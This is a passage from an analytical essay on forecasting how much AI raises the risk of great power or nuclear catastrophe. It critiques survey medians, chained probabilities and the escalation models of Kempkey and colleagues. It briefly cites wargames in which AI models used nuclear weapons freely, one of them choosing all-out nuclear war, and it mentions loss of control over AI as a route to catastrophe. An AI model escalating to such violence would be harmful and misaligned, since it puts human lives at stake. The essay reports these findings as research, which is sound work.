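The instruction may not work perfectly, since people find it hard to ignore what they would infer from an event. Giving a non-political reason for fast or slow progress, such as the technical dead end suggested earlier, would help. Researchers could also ask forecasters for the risk of war at a given level of rivalry. In the example above, a forecaster would answer 10% for high rivalry whether AI progress was fast or slow, and the false effect would disappear. But if AI increases rivalry, holding rivalry fixed would also remove a real effect, as controlling for income does in studies of heat and war.

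The gap between 2% and 10% in the 2026 panel is probably mostly due to AI's own effect on risk, because an AI system that can only assist office workers has few ways to kill a tenth of humanity. But some of the gap may reflect the conditions that produce rapid progress. Progress is more likely to be rapid in a world where companies are racing and governments don't stop them, and that world would be more dangerous at any given level of AI. It should be much harder to separate AI's effect from these conditions for a war that AI only makes more likely, since great power rivalry is a leading cause of both wars and investment in AI.

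### Why medians can't be subtracted

There is also a simple arithmetical problem with the gap between 2% and 10%. Each figure is the middle answer to one question, and the person in the middle for one question may be far from the middle for the other. Three invented forecasters could produce the panel's medians like this:

| Forecaster | Risk if AI is slow | Risk if AI is rapid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
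| A | 0.5% | 10% | 9.5 points |
| B | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
| C | 9% | 12% | 3 points |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 3 points |

The medians differ by 8 points, but the median of the individual differences is only 3 points. The same problem affects the panel's fivefold increase, which is a ratio of two medians, so the typical expert may expect a larger or smaller increase.

In the nuclear study, multiplying the median estimates overstates the median reduction in risk. The median estimate of the risk was 5%, and the median estimate of how much the AI policy would cut it was 20%, which suggests a reduction of 1 percentage point. When Williams and colleagues calculated the reduction for each expert separately, the median was 0.5 points. For the test ban treaty, multiplying the medians gives 0.5 points, but the median of the experts' individual reductions was 0.05.

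The solution is to calculate each person's difference first and then take the median, as the institute did for AI's share of total risk. Subtracting one average from another is also valid, but a few people who answer 50% or 90% can raise an average a lot.

A median also doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. For an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. If the two groups were the same size, the median for all 22 could fall anywhere between those figures, at a value nobody believed. The expert panel is less divided, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its forecasts still came from disagreement between experts, and the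 other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Forecasters' record on rare events

Forecasts by groups of people are quite reliable on ordinary questions. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* compared forecasts on about a million questions and contracts from four platforms with what happened. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the forecasts generally matched how often events occurred but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

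This is much weaker evidence for a forecast of 1% over 25 years. To tell whether events that a group rates at 1% happen 1% of the time rather than 2%, we would need about 1,000 unrelated questions. Websites can collect that many questions about elections and share prices, but not about nuclear wars. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill also comes from questions that resolved within one to six months, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge.

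Waiting to see what happens won't do much to settle which forecast is better either. If no nuclear catastrophe has happened by 2045, that will favor the superforecasters' 1% over the experts' 5%, but it will shift the odds between them by only about 4% (0.99 divided by 0.95). In Senator Richard Lugar's 2005 survey of 79 security experts, the median estimate was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. No attack occurred, but this is only slight evidence against that estimate, which left an 80% chance of no attack.

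The longest record comes from *Long range subjective probability* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023), which scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can help over decades, at least with slow-moving subjects. But the paper also recalculated the scores as if history had gone differently, and found that a single nuclear war before 2022 would have eliminated the specialists' advantage.

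In the 1997 survey, nuclear experts and non-experts gave almost the same chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047. The median was 29% among the 11 experts and 30% among the 23 non-experts.

Researchers have tried to score forecasts before the events are due. In the nuclear study, participants also predicted what the median expert would say, and Williams and colleagues cite evidence that people rewarded for such predictions can forecast as accurately as people rewarded for being right. Scoring these predictions is a sensible way to make participants take more care. But someone could score perfectly by knowing their colleagues' opinions, and researchers couldn't tell from the scores if the whole profession was wrong about nuclear deterrence.

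### Forecasters' record on AI

Forecasters' record is clearer on questions about AI, because these resolve quickly. Experts and superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a test of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was only five problems out of 15, so luck may have helped. But the institute had already found that both groups underestimated progress on three other tests, and the virology result fits this pattern.

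The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 panel members, a mix of experts and superforecasters, gave in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, on a par with electricity, rose from 38% to 53%.

If forecasters still underestimate how fast AI will progress, their overall estimate of the risk is probably too low, even if their estimates for each scenario are right. For example, a forecaster who puts the risk at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and who sees a 25% chance of rapid progress, would estimate the overall risk at 4%. If the chance of rapid progress is really 75%, that estimate should be 8%.

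Their estimates for each scenario could also be too high or too low, and accurate forecasts of technology wouldn't show that the estimates are right. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Most of its technical predictions held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and then AI agents, but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions didn't. Nardo argues that this is because people can forecast AI's abilities by extending a steady trend, while politics has no such trends. One scenario is a small sample, but forecasting AI's effect on war requires both technical and political predictions, and the political ones are harder.

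Forecasts of the risk by 2030 have also differed widely. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%. The median expert in the 2026 panel put it at 0.3%, thirty times as high. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, that will be almost no evidence for one estimate over the other, because both put the chance of that outcome above 99%.

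In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading AI models for forecasts. Their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe with AI as its proximate cause was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Their median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 19%. All of these figures except the one for 2030 are about two to three times the panel's. The individual models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

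There is some reason to take the models' forecasts seriously, because an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark that July. But the benchmark consists of questions whose answers become known, so it can't show that the models are any better than people at judging events that have never happened. The models also learned from what people have written, including many of the surveys described here, so their forecasts aren't independent of human ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but the first remaining challenge it lists is whether they can make conditional forecasts. Estimating AI's effect on the risk of war requires a conditional forecast and a reason to believe that the condition is a cause.

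## Can the risk be calculated step by step?

An analyst can split the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate each one and multiply the estimates, instead of asking forecasters for AI's whole effect at once. The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman did this for nuclear war, considering only crises over Cuba. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) reports his estimates that events which could start such a crisis occur at a rate of 6% a year, that 33% of them lead to a major crisis, and that 10% to 50% of major crises lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 0.2% to 1% a year.

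In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang take a similar approach to AI. They ask whether smaller wars, in an era of capable AI, increase the risk from great power war, catastrophic terrorism and loss of control over AI systems. Smaller wars here include every conflict that isn't between great powers, such as civil wars and proxy wars, where outside powers support opposing sides instead of fighting each other.

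### Two models of escalation

Model A follows a single smaller war as it grows:

$P(\text{great power war} \mid \text{smaller war}) = R_{\text{war}} \times R_{\text{inv}} \times R_{\text{esc}} \times (1 - R_{\text{de}})$

Here $R_{\text{war}}$ is the rate of smaller wars that great powers could plausibly join, $R_{\text{inv}}$ the chance that they join on opposing sides, $R_{\text{esc}}$ the chance that this escalates to a direct confrontation, and $R_{\text{de}}$ the chance that leaders de-escalate. Their most acute example is the South China Sea, where China regularly confronts Philippine ships near Second Thomas Shoal. The United States has a treaty to defend the Philippines.

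Model B covers wars that make the world more dangerous without escalating themselves:

$P(\text{great power war} \mid \text{smaller wars}) = E \times R_{\text{crisis}} \times R_{\text{crisis} \to \text{war}}$

$R_{\text{crisis}}$ is the background rate of crises between great powers, and $R_{\text{crisis} \to \text{war}}$ is the chance that a crisis becomes a war. The multiplier $E$ is the effect of smaller wars on the total risk. If there is a great power crisis every two years and 2% of crises lead to war, the risk is 1% a year before applying $E$. If $E$ is 1.2, the risk rises to 1.2%.

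Kempkey and colleagues give several reasons why $E$ might be above 1. Disinformation from smaller wars can reduce trust between great powers. Countries can also switch patrons, as three military governments in the Sahel did when they expelled French forces and turned to Russia. And armies use smaller wars to test weapons. In Ukraine, an AI system that scans drone footage flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Other governments have responded to the war by spending more on autonomous weapons.

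For terrorism, they multiply the rate of attempted attacks by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm a successful attack causes. They give no formula for loss of control, because they think the evidence is too speculative and numbers would look falsely precise.

### Directions without sizes

These are their verdicts on what will happen as AI advances:

| Route | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Proxy wars draw in great powers | Somewhat likely to raise the chance of great power war, perhaps only slightly |
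| Relations between great powers worsen | Likely to be destabilising, by an uncertain amount |
| Weapons testing speeds up arms races | Arms races likely to intensify, with an uncertain and possibly modest effect on war |
| Terrorists learn skills in war zones | Success rate highly likely to rise, attempts unlikely to |
| AI helps terrorists plan attacks | Attempts and success rate likely to rise |
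| AI helps armed groups coordinate | A realistic possibility that attempts, success and severity all rise |
| War leads to loss of control over AI | Plausible, but the most speculative |

The wording comes from a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which "likely" means a probability of 55% to 75%. "Somewhat likely" isn't on the scale, so it has no agreed range. A verdict that the success rate is likely to rise gives only the probability of some increase, so the verdict would be the same whether the expected rise was 1% or 1,000%.

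Kempkey and colleagues give no estimates of size because their evidence doesn't support any. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels, for example, rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. That shows how quickly armed groups can adopt a technology, but it is little help in estimating the chance that one of them will kill millions of people.

This caution is sensible, but it undermines their main conclusion. They set out to test the view that smaller wars are less than a tenth as important as great power wars as a source of catastrophic risk, and they find it poorly supported for great power war and terrorism. But a list of directions can't test a claim about size, since every verdict in the table could be the same whether smaller wars accounted for 1% of the risk or half of it. They acknowledge that they haven't calculated a ratio, yet they argue that the burden of proof should shift to people who think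 the gap is large, when it would be fairer to say that nobody has measured the gap.

It can also be unclear whether a product will rise or fall when its factors move in opposite directions. If AI makes great powers 30% more likely to join a smaller war but 25% less likely to escalate once in it, the overall risk falls by 2.5%. Kempkey and colleagues take this possibility seriously because a government that can deny its involvement can also back out quietly. Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and its confrontation with NATO became much more dangerous only when it abandoned that approach and invaded in 2022.

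Their multiplier also measures the effect of smaller wars, not of AI. If smaller wars raise the risk by 20% without advanced AI and by 26% with it, AI itself raises the risk by 5% through this route (1.26 / 1.20 = 1.05).

### The Cold War record

None of the dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War became a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to successful crisis management. Leaders had hours to decide, could talk to each other directly, recognised each other's limits and kept some distance from their proxies. The researchers worry that AI will weaken these protections, for example by speeding up decisions or increasing disinformation during a crisis.

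If there were 40 proxy wars and none led to catastrophe, that record is compatible with any risk up to about 7% per war. But it limits only the probability that dangerous pressure to escalate arises multiplied by the probability that leaders fail to contain it. Such pressure could have arisen in 41% of the wars, with leaders containing it at least 83% of the time, or in 1% of them, with crisis management making no difference.

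Their evidence that the pressure was high is weaker than it looks. They cite the political scientist Paul Huth's study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally. The commitment failed to stop the adversary from escalating in 41.4% of them. But an attack on an ally isn't a war between great powers, so this figure would be far too high as an estimate of $R_{\text{esc}}$. They also report that American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms from 1977 to 1984. Most of these presumably had nothing to do with proxy wars, and none led to a launch, which suggests that a typical alarm was not very dangerous.

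The figure of zero depends on whether China counts as a great power in the Korean War, when Chinese and American troops fought each other from 1950 to 1953. If it does, one proxy war became a great power war, and the rate is one in 40, or 2.5%. This matters for AI because the rivalry that most worries analysts today is between the same two countries.

Better evidence could help show whether crisis management prevented war or the risk was low to begin with. If management prevented war, archives should contain cases where leaders were moving towards an attack but stopped because of a message from the other side or a rule that slowed them down. If the risk was low, the archives should show that leaders rarely considered fighting. Researchers could also compare similar crises before and after Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, or rivals that communicate well with rivals that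 don't. If management prevents war, crises should escalate further where communication is poor.

An incident may also have ended safely because of luck. If it did so only because a pilot happened to turn back in time, it is evidence of high risk and poor management.

Counting proxy wars would also give too much weight to the low-risk ones. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban Missile Crisis probably contained more than 10% of all the risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence, although it was only 0.13% of that time. If he is right, most proxy wars barely tested deterrence, and the record contains only a handful of real tests.

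How much harm AI could do by speeding up decisions depends partly on why leaders have avoided war. Faster decisions might matter little if fear of nuclear weapons kept leaders far from war, but losing a few hours of thinking time could be disastrous if careful management repeatedly prevented it.

### When a rate is not a probability

Model A's units are inconsistent. Kempkey and colleagues describe every input as a conditional probability, but their appendix defines $R_{\text{war}}$ as a frequency. Suppose ten suitable wars start each year, great powers join half of them, 40% of those escalate, and leaders fail to contain 60% of the escalations. The product is 1.2, which can't be a probability.

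It is the expected number of great power wars per year. If wars arise independently, the chance of at least one over $T$ years is

$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda q T}$

where $\lambda$ is the number of smaller wars per year and $q$ is the chance that any one of them becomes a great power war. In this example $q$ is 0.12, so the chance in one year is 70%. The correction hardly matters when the numbers are small, because an expected 0.012 wars a year gives a probability of 1.19%. That is why Hellman could treat his 6% a year as a probability.

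*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) correctly distinguishes the expected number of attempts to build nuclear weapons from the chance of at least one. It assumes that attempts occur at a constant rate of 0.05 a year and calculates the cumulative risk over ten years. At that rate we would expect half an attempt per decade, but the chance of at least one is 39%.

The left side of Model A is also the chance of a great power war given that a smaller war has occurred, so the rate of smaller wars shouldn't be on the right side. Including it makes any one war look more dangerous just because other wars are happening elsewhere. The terrorism formula estimates harm per year, so it is right to include attempts per year. But expected harm doesn't distinguish a hundred attacks that each kill 100 people from one that kills 10,000, and a catastrophe would be far larger than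 either.

Model B also multiplies by a frequency. Its baseline, the rate of great power crises in the absence of smaller wars, is hard to measure because there has been no period without smaller wars. Kempkey and colleagues point to a database of 512 international crises from 1918 to 2021, about five a year, but it isn't limited to great power crises, and smaller wars may have helped to cause some of them. Multiplying a rate from these data by $E$ would count the effect of smaller wars twice.

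### How chains go wrong

Even with the right units, multiplying averages gives the wrong answer if the steps depend on each other. Suppose one smaller war in ten involves allies of rival great powers. In those wars, the great powers have an 80% chance of joining and, if they join, a 20% chance of fighting each other. In all other wars, the chances are 10% and 1%. The averages across all wars are 17% and 2.9%, which multiply to 0.5%. The true risk per war is 1.7%, more than three times as high, because the wars that great powers are likely to join are also the ones likely to escalate.

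The solution is to use the escalation rate among wars that great powers join, which is 9.9% here. Kempkey and colleagues recommend assessing particular pairs of countries, since about 5% of pairs account for a disproportionate share of wars.

When people list many steps, they often forget to raise the probability of later steps on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, which implied a 1.6% chance of winning. Once Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning implied 25%, but prediction markets implied about 75%. A candidate who passes four difficult stages is probably stronger than he first appeared, so his chances at the remaining stages are higher.

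Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that people who refuse to assign high probabilities to individual steps can make almost anything look impossible. Ten steps at 80% each have a combined probability of only 11%. The same objection applies to the earlier chain from job loss to war, which multiplied three or four guesses of 30%. If mass unemployment did cause severe unrest, that unrest might be unusually likely to bring down a government, so that step could deserve more than 30%.

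Chains also leave out some routes to catastrophe. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, calls his estimate a lower bound because it ignores every crisis that doesn't involve Cuba. Model A similarly omits a great power war that begins with a direct clash, such as a collision between Chinese and American warships.

Adding more routes to catastrophe can cause the opposite error. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a forum post, explains how listing many ways an event might happen can make it look likely. Twenty routes with a 2% chance each add up to 40%. If they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 33%. If they all require the same crisis between great powers, that chance could be as low as 2%.

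Adding up the risk from overlapping routes can give more than the total, as the 2024 nuclear survey shows. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030, and would multiply the forecast of nuclear catastrophe by 2.3 if it happened. On those figures, futures with an invasion account for 58% of the risk (25% × 2.3). The same calculation with the answers Williams and colleagues report gives 30% for fighting between Russia and a NATO country other than the United States (10% × 3) and 28% for fighting between India and Pakistan (20% × 1.4). These three shares already sum to 116%, partly because some futures contain more than one of the conflicts. Multiplying medians also gives only approximate shares.

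*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* includes the spread of AI to more armed groups in both the arms race route and the terrorism route. Kempkey and colleagues warn that treating the two routes as independent could count this trend twice. Adding Models A and B could cause a similar error, because a proxy war that brings great powers into a standoff is a step in Model A and a crisis in Model B.

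Finally, errors multiply along with the estimates. Suppose an analyst knows each of four inputs to within a factor of 3 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 9. If all four errors go the same way, the product can be wrong by a factor of 81. With an estimate of 1%, the true risk could then be anywhere from about 0.01% to 81%.

Engineers developed this kind of step-by-step analysis for nuclear power plants, where they can test pumps and valves and record how often they fail. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) notes that the results can contain large uncertainties and depend heavily on assumptions. That is a more serious problem for great power war, since nobody can test a crisis repeatedly. Breaking the risk into steps is still useful for finding which assumption two people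 disagree about.

### An illustrative estimate

A very short chain has just two inputs, a baseline risk $b$ and a multiplier $m$ for AI's effect on it:

$\text{added risk} = b \times (m - 1)$

For the baseline, take the chance that nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045, which the median superforecaster put at 1% and the median expert at 5%. For the multiplier, try 0.9 (AI makes catastrophe slightly less likely), 1.1 and 1.5. The results illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast:

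| Baseline | AI multiplier 0.9 | AI multiplier 1.1 | AI multiplier 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.1 points | +0.1 points | +0.5 points |
| 5% | −0.5 points | +0.5 points | +2.5 points |

The multiplier matters most, and it alone determines whether AI adds to the risk or reduces it. With a 5% baseline, changing the multiplier moves the result by 3 percentage points, while changing the baseline moves it by at most 2. There is also much less evidence about the multiplier, because 151 experts and superforecasters estimated the baseline, but nobody asked them to estimate AI's total effect.

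Some evidence supports a multiplier of 0.9. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of specialists who considered both how AI tools could reduce nuclear risk and the dangers of using AI in nuclear command. In the 2024 survey, the median expert thought a secure crisis communications network linking all nuclear-armed states would reduce the risk by 25%, and the median superforecaster thought 15%. If AI provided even part of that benefit, for example by exposing forgeries or translating messages quickly, a 10% reduction would be plausible. But no one has shown that AI provides this benefit in a real crisis.

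The best support for a multiplier of 1.1 comes from the same survey's question about limiting AI in nuclear command. The median superforecaster thought this policy would reduce the risk by 7%, and the median expert thought 20%. These answers imply that without the policy, AI in nuclear command multiplies the risk by about 1.08 or 1.25. The middle half of the experts' answers imply multipliers from 1.04 to 1.67, so 1.5 isn't an extreme view among them. But the policy's effect is only a rough guide to AI's effect.

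The case for a multiplier of 1.5 relies mainly on arguments about rapid change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) traces the fear of shifts in power to Thucydides. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that small AI-guided drones and autonomous weapons could disable command systems, and that a race leaves governments less time to negotiate. These are good reasons to think the multiplier could be well above 1, but not to choose 1.5 over 1.2 or 3.

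Simulated crises don't help much in estimating the size of the risk either, because different games suggest very different levels of danger. In Payne's 21 games, the models used tactical nuclear weapons freely, but only one, Gemini 3 Flash, ever deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. For *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. They expected escalation, but in their first game the players avoided war, although there were nuclear demonstrations.

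The baseline also has problems. The forecasters knew that AI was advancing, so their 1% and 5% presumably include its effects. If 5% is the risk with AI and the multiplier is 1.5, the risk without AI is 3.3%, and AI adds 1.7 percentage points instead of 2.5. The threshold of 10 million deaths is also far below a catastrophe. If only one such disaster in ten went on to kill a tenth of humanity, and AI didn't change that proportion, every figure in the table would be ten times smaller. The estimate also leaves out biological weapons, conventional war and political collapse.

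### Ranges and correlations

Using two medians as baselines hides most of the disagreement. With a baseline of 18.5%, the 75th percentile of the experts' forecasts, the added risk ranges from −1.85 to +9.25 percentage points.

An analyst can instead assign probabilities to the possible values of each input. Suppose the two original baselines are equally likely, and the multiplier has a 25% chance of being 0.9, a 50% chance of being 1.1 and a 25% chance of being 1.5. If the inputs are independent, the average added risk is 0.45 percentage points. About 70% of that comes from the combination of the higher baseline and the 1.5 multiplier, which has only a 12.5% chance of occurring. There is a 25% chance that AI reduces the risk.

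But the inputs may be related. If nuclear deterrence is fragile, the baseline risk is high and AI probably has more opportunity to make things worse. Suppose a 1.5 multiplier has a 40% chance when the baseline is 5% and a 10% chance when it is 1%, while a 0.9 multiplier has a 10% chance when the baseline is 5% and a 40% chance when it is 1%. Each input has the same overall probabilities as before, but the average added risk rises from 0.45 to 0.63 percentage points. If the higher multiplier were instead more likely with the lower baseline, with the same chances swapped, the average would be 0.27 points.

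Correlation between AI's effects on different steps can matter even more. Suppose AI multiplies the frequency of great power war by either 0.8 or 1.4, with equal probability, and does the same to the chance that such a war becomes a catastrophe. With a baseline risk of 5%, the results are:

| Relationship between the two effects | Possible total multipliers | Average added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.64, 1.12 or 1.96 | +1.05 points |
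| Both rise or both fall | 0.64 or 1.96 | +1.5 points |
| One rises and the other falls | 1.12 | +0.6 points |

The effects would rise together if AI gave leaders less time to think, since that could make both war and the use of nuclear weapons more likely. They would move in opposite directions if states replaced pilots with drones and clashed more often over smaller stakes. If the effects always move together, AI is equally likely to remove 1.8 points of risk or add 4.8. If they always move in opposite directions, AI adds 0.6 points in every case. An analyst who assumed the steps were independent would put the chance of the 4.8-point increase at 25%, but it could be anywhere from zero to 50%.
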